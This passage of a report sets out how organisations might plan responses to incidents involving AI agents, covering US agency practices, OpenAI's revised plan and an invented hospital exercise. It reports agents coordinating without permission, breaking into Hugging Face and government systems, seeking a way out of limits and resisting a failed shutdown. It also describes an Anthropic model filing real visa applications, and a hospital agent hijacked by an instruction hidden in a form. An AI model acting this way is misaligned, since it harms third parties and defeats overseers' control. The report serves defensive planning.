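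Every incident needs someone who must decide about containment and warnings, even if the decision is to wait. Containment is not always right. Colonial Pipeline's shutdown, for example, left its customers without fuel. Warnings can also be unwise. If responders suspect that an employee tampered with a model, they should not email the whole staff about it.

Dividing the work by task also has the weaknesses of parallel responsibilities in government. A task-based plan therefore still needs one incident lead, who keeps the incident's label up to date and takes on any job without an owner.

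### When the tasks conflict

Suppose an agent is sending customers' records to an unknown address at a rate of 40 a minute. Its working notes might explain why, but they exist only in the computer's memory and will vanish if someone shuts the agent down. Copying the notes first would take 15 minutes, during which another 600 records would leak. If responders shut the agent down first, they may never learn what it was doing. But they could cut the machine's network connection in one minute, which would limit the further leak to 40 records and leave the notes intact.

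Before choosing between containing an incident and preserving evidence, responders should look for a step that does both. OpenAI did this on 5 July 2026, when it took its compromised package service offline but preserved the storage. Later that month it reinstalled the software on compromised machines, which removes an intruder but destroys any data that hasn't been copied.

Sometimes no such step exists, so the plan should specify which task comes first. A reasonable default is to stop the system immediately if anyone could be physically hurt, and otherwise to allow a short, fixed time for copying evidence. Robert Saul, who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, recommends preparing a containment decision tree. In slides for NIST's May workshop, Saul (2026) lists the questions it should cover, including what staff can isolate without breaking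 the live service and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

Warning victims can also conflict with gathering evidence. Investigators may want to watch an intruder for a day before it learns it has been noticed, while the victim wants to know immediately. A private call asking the victim to save its logs and say nothing publicly until the next morning will often satisfy both. If responders do delay a warning, they should write down why and when the delay ends, because otherwise a one-day delay can easily become a month.

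### What the US agencies advise

The most detailed official advice is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The three agencies sort their ten practices by stage, so most of the advice does not depend on knowing why an agent misbehaved. Two of the practices concern monitoring, and the table covers the other eight, with some details from CyberScoop and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

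| Stage | Practice | What it involves | Use when the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Telling agents the limits of their task, writing down the intended response to defined scenarios, and building ways to stop agents quickly | A quick stop works for any cause, but staff may face a scenario nobody defined |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of the organisation and staff | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, and a channel for reports from affected outsiders | An outsider can report something before anyone knows what it is |
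| Respond | 5. Evidence | Logs that resist tampering, and a reconstruction of what the agents did | Later responders can test another explanation |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping unwanted activity under a policy on when to take a model or test offline | Staff need not agree on the cause first |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Stronger containment, with executives deciding on a restart after they have heard the risks | The restart decision is a natural time to review the label |
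| Report | 8. Affected parties | Coordination with those the agents have affected | They may hold evidence against the label |
| Report | 9. Government | Notice of incidents, and a way to share near misses | An agency may recognise a pattern across companies |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing information about the incident | Strangers with a missing piece can come forward |

Two of these practices might have changed events in July 2026. Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, and a well-known channel for outside reports would have given it somewhere to send a question. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July after repairing one flaw. Under the seventh practice, executives would have had to hear what else could go wrong before the restart, although staff could only have told them about risks the staff knew of.

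None of the ten practices covers reclassification or handover. If a developer discovers a planted instruction on the third day, it no longer has a control incident by the agencies' definition. NIST's general guidance for cybersecurity incidents, which the agencies build on, would then apply. The developer still needs the evidence and someone still has to contact the victims, so its plan should state that the people already handling these tasks continue after the reclassification.

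Even the agencies describe a control incident in different ways. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording could include the planted instruction and leave out an incident confined to the developer, whereas the joint guide leaves out the planted instruction and includes the developer's incident. The guide also leaves a common severity score for future work, so for now two companies that are each dealing with half of the same incident may rate it quite differently.

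### OpenAI's four changes

In August OpenAI announced four changes to its response plan, worded mostly as things it would do:

1. **Severity triggers.** OpenAI will define which behaviour staff must escalate, and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples include attempts to get round limits, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security.
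2. **An escalation protocol.** Staff will assess and pass on warnings in a set way, whether they come from automatic monitors or from employees.
3. **Named teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
4. **Decision rights.** The plan will make clear who may pause activity, isolate systems, order other containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

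The triggers would have been the most useful change that summer. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and OpenAI later connected the alert of 27 June with the same kind of coordination. The new rule would have required staff to escalate unauthorised coordination even if they had called both events a curiosity of testing. But if the severity levels had rated a few notes between agents as minor, staff might have made the same decision to let the run continue.

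Clear decision rights matter most for restarts and notices. OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare intrusion two weeks before the company announced these changes on 26 August, but Services Australia did not learn of it until two weeks after the announcement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether nobody had the right to send the notice or somebody had it and chose to wait. Assigning that right in a plan fixes the first problem, but fixing the second also requires a deadline.

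In September OpenAI added *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and published six reports with it. But OpenAI's description of the four changes includes no rules for recording doubts about a label or reopening a closed incident. The responders on 5 July would have needed both, because they had a plausible explanation and had repaired the fault it implied.

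### A proposal for the first 72 hours

One early proposal, which its author offered for criticism, sets out how a developer, outside experts and officials might share the first three days of an incident involving an advanced model. It separates the authority to diagnose the incident from the authority to decide what risks the public should bear. The three periods overlap:

| Period | Main work | Who has the main role |
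|---|---|---|
| First hours | Save the logs, record which version of the model was running, pause access where possible, and separate what people saw from what they think it means | The developer |
| Next stage | Test rival explanations, estimate the consequences, then decide whether to restrict the model or warn others | Outside experts for the diagnosis, accountable officials for the decision |
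| By the third day | Tell the public what has happened to the model and when to expect news, and give sensitive details only to those who need them | Officials, with the developer and the experts |

The developer's preliminary report would rank the competing explanations, give a level of confidence for each conclusion, and list the missing evidence. It would also record disagreements among the investigators, because a summary for executives tends to drop the minority view, which may be the right one in an incident that changes character.

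OpenAI's experience casts doubt on the proposal's assumption that outside experts can start almost at once. After linking its agents to the incident at Hugging Face, the company took nine days to agree terms with METR and Redwood Research, and the researchers published four weeks after that. To meet a 72-hour timetable, a developer would need a signed contract and secure access ready before any incident. The 72 hours would also have to run from detection, because if they had started with the first harm at Hugging Face, they would have ended before OpenAI knew it was involved.

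Three days is also a long time for a victim to wait. The proposal lets officials warn some affected parties earlier, but a hospital that an agent has broken into should not have to wait for officials to decide. The developer can warn the hospital itself in the first hours.

### Objections to the current plans

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Only one of the ten practices is mainly about affected parties, though the channel for outside reports also helps them. The agencies had good reason to address developers, since only developers can stop the agents and read most of the logs. But victims have different work to do, often without knowing that a developer is involved.

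A self-check from the security training organisation SANS shows what a victim's plan might cover: whom to call if a supplier's test broke into the organisation's systems, what to request, and what the organisation would owe its own customers. It also covers whether the organisation could switch to a model it controls if its usual provider refused to analyse the evidence, as happened to Hugging Face. The industry framework in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) treats the responsibilities of providers and consumers separately. The objection is therefore right about the gap, but a companion guide for victims would fill it better than changes to the developers' guide.

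Another complaint is that the practices are voluntary, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to follow them. Defenders of the practices can reply that voluntary advice is quicker to revise, which is useful when the methods are only months old, and that companies are under other pressure. Hoefer notes that the White House task force has told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and that insurers and courts could use incident reports to judge which precautions work. But no new law backs the task force's demand. OpenAI itself asks governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to require developers, deployers and others to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but that doesn't make the request wrong. Legislators could make a few simple duties compulsory, such as keeping logs and naming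 a contact, and leave the technical methods to guidance.

Compulsory records could also discourage candour because, as Hoefer points out, plaintiffs and prosecutors can use them too. A log of evidence against the working label would be especially awkward because it would show that someone had doubts. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, and legislators could similarly protect part of an AI incident report. The protection should not cover the underlying facts, or a company could hide them by putting them in the report.

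The last objection is that established security practice is already enough. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in leading developers' security, which suggests they had not fully applied what security teams already knew. NIST has published advice on incident response since 1991. The government's AI policy, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, is to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine". In an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Saul also calls the standard sequence of preparation, detection, containment and review proven, but adds that each phase needs rethinking when a model or an agent is under attack.

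Better ordinary security would probably have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI, but it would not have helped responders understand why the agents kept looking for a way out. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's standard guidance is also written for cybersecurity incidents. Some AI incidents, however, involve no break-in. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Nobody had hacked anything, so a security team might reasonably have said it was not their job.

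### What a plan needs for a change of character

The incident log should have a field for the **working label** and, next to it, one for the **evidence against it**. The second field should never be empty. If nobody can think of any evidence against the label, the incident lead writes down what would count as such evidence and who might have it. In New York, a one-line entry could have read "state laboratory finds no St. Louis virus; crows are dying."

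The plan should fix review times in advance, so that nobody has to challenge a confident colleague to get a review. A company might review the incident's classification after six hours, after 24 hours, and then once a day. It should also hold a review before any restart, any public statement about the cause, and the closing of the incident. Someone from outside the response should attend each review and speak first.

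**Triggers that do not depend on the incident's label** require people to act on what they can observe, for example that an agent has entered an outsider's computer, that someone has lost the ability to stop a system, or that a person may be hurt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms works the same way. The response that a trigger sets off also has to work, unlike the automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI in September.

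When the lead passes to another team, the outgoing and incoming owners should go through a **handover checklist** together:

- the working label, the evidence against it and the main rival explanation
- each containment step still in force, and what might happen if someone lifted it
- where the evidence is, and who has handled it
- whom the team has told, in what words, and which statements now need correcting
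- every deadline that is running, and who will meet it
- decisions that nobody has yet made
- the exact time of the handover, and who needs to hear about it

Finally, the plan should name a **person who can reopen a closed incident** without permission from the team that closed it. Staff should send this person any later report that resembles a closed case. At OpenAI, such a person might have thought of the 5 July takeover when reading Hugging Face's notice on 17 July. The job should not go to anyone who would have to explain why a product launch was delayed.

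The evidence for these parts is uneven:

| Part | Evidence from cases | What remains only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Label with evidence against it | In New York and at OpenAI, people outside the main response held evidence that did not fit | That writing it down would have changed anyone's mind |
| Fixed review times | Incident command already uses a new plan for each 12 or 24 hours | The particular times, and their use for reclassification |
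| Triggers that do not depend on the label | US directive HSPD-5 has used conditions unrelated to cause since 2003, and OpenAI now has its 30-minute rule | The best thresholds for AI incidents |
| Handover checklist | The Pentagon handover went well, while the FBI and the NTSB lost track of a report on TWA 800 | The items specific to AI |
| Person who can reopen an incident | The NTSB accepts petitions to reconsider a finding, and rejected one about TWA 800 in 2014 | Its use inside an AI company |

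The best evidence is for handovers, and some of it comes from medicine. Nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard way, and medical errors fell by 23%, according to results published in 2014. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. It also tested the whole programme, which included much more than a checklist.

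### What exercises have shown so far

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions as an organiser feeds them news of an invented emergency. CISA ran two on AI security incidents in 2024. The first brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA published the playbook, which is mostly about sharing information, in January 2025.

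Public accounts of these exercises cover their aims and participants much more than what went wrong, so they offer little evidence on whether responders notice a wrong label. The first exercise also defined an incident in a way that could leave out attacks by AI systems on unrelated systems. An incident had to disrupt an AI system's behaviour and endanger that system, another system that it enabled or created, or information stored on either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later, the main victim was a company whose servers OpenAI's models had neither enabled nor created. Cisco lists OpenAI, the FBI and the NSA among the participants in one of CISA's exercises, so some of the relevant organisations had already met, though perhaps to practise for a different kind of incident.

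In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Its slides divide AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as user error, and intentional ones, such as tampering with training data. An organiser could start players with one type of incident and switch it to the other halfway through.

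In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a large exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic. Its draft report found that agencies were unclear about one another's roles and that the laws putting the health department in charge were inadequate and sometimes in conflict. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, and in March 2020 FEMA replaced the health department as lead coordinator of the federal response. The exercise had found a real weakness, but too late or with too little effect for anyone to fix it. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic exercises because checklists and plans alone do not expose their blind spots. Crimson Contagion suggests that agencies should also make someone responsible for fixing each fault by a set date.

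### An exercise for a hospital

In the following invented exercise, an Italian hospital uses an AI agent to send bills and check patients' insurance. The players know only that the agent has a problem.

| Time | What the players learn | Working label | Owner | Containment | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The agent has billed 60 patients twice | Billing fault | Finance department | Stop the agent from sending anything, but let it keep checking insurance | The 60 patients and the agent's supplier |
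| Monday, 3 p.m. | The second bills went to an address that belongs to no patient or insurer | Data leak | Privacy team | Cut the agent's access to medical details and copy its logs | Data protection authority by 3 p.m. on Thursday, and a correction to the 60 patients |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | An outsider had hidden an instruction in an insurance form | Outside attack | Security team | Withdraw the agent | Police, the insurer, the cybersecurity authority by 10 a.m. on Wednesday, and the supplier again, so that it can warn other hospitals |
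| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The pharmacy cannot release medicines to 40 patients without the agent's insurance checks | Service outage, with the attack still open | Medical director for patient care, security team for the attack | Release the medicines without the checks and keep the agent off | Wards, the pharmacy, waiting patients and the health authority |

On Monday morning the finance team has a clue that its label may be wrong, because all 60 patients have the same insurer and a general billing fault would affect everyone. If the team writes this down, the reviewers can start from it at 3 p.m. Stopping the agent from sending anything also ends the leak six hours before anyone knows about it. The organiser then tries to tempt the players into a mistake by having a finance manager ask to delete the duplicate bills so that nobody chases the patients for money. The bills contain the unknown address,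 so the players should cancel them and keep copies.

The handover on Tuesday morning is a test of the checklist, because the security team takes the lead while the privacy team still has to notify the data protection authority by Thursday. If neither team says aloud who will send the notification, each may assume the other will.

Until Tuesday morning, only the players' knowledge of the incident changes. The outage is a new event, which the players cause by withdrawing the agent. By 10 a.m. the agent can no longer send anything or read medical details, so the hospital could safely have spent an hour asking each department what it used the agent for. If players ask, they will hear from the pharmacy before they withdraw the agent, and the organiser can then let the patients have their medicines on time. Otherwise, they learn at 2 p.m. that the incident needs two labels and two owners, because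 they still have to deal with the attack as well as the outage.

The organiser should record how long each team takes to change its label once it has the evidence, how many tasks lack an owner after each handover, and whether the patients receive a correction. A hospital association could run the exercise with 20 teams, randomly assigning ten to a plan organised by incident type and ten to a plan organised by task. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI incidents. Twenty teams would be too few to detect a small difference, but if the task-based plan saved no time even in an exercise built around changing labels, its supporters would need to reconsider it.
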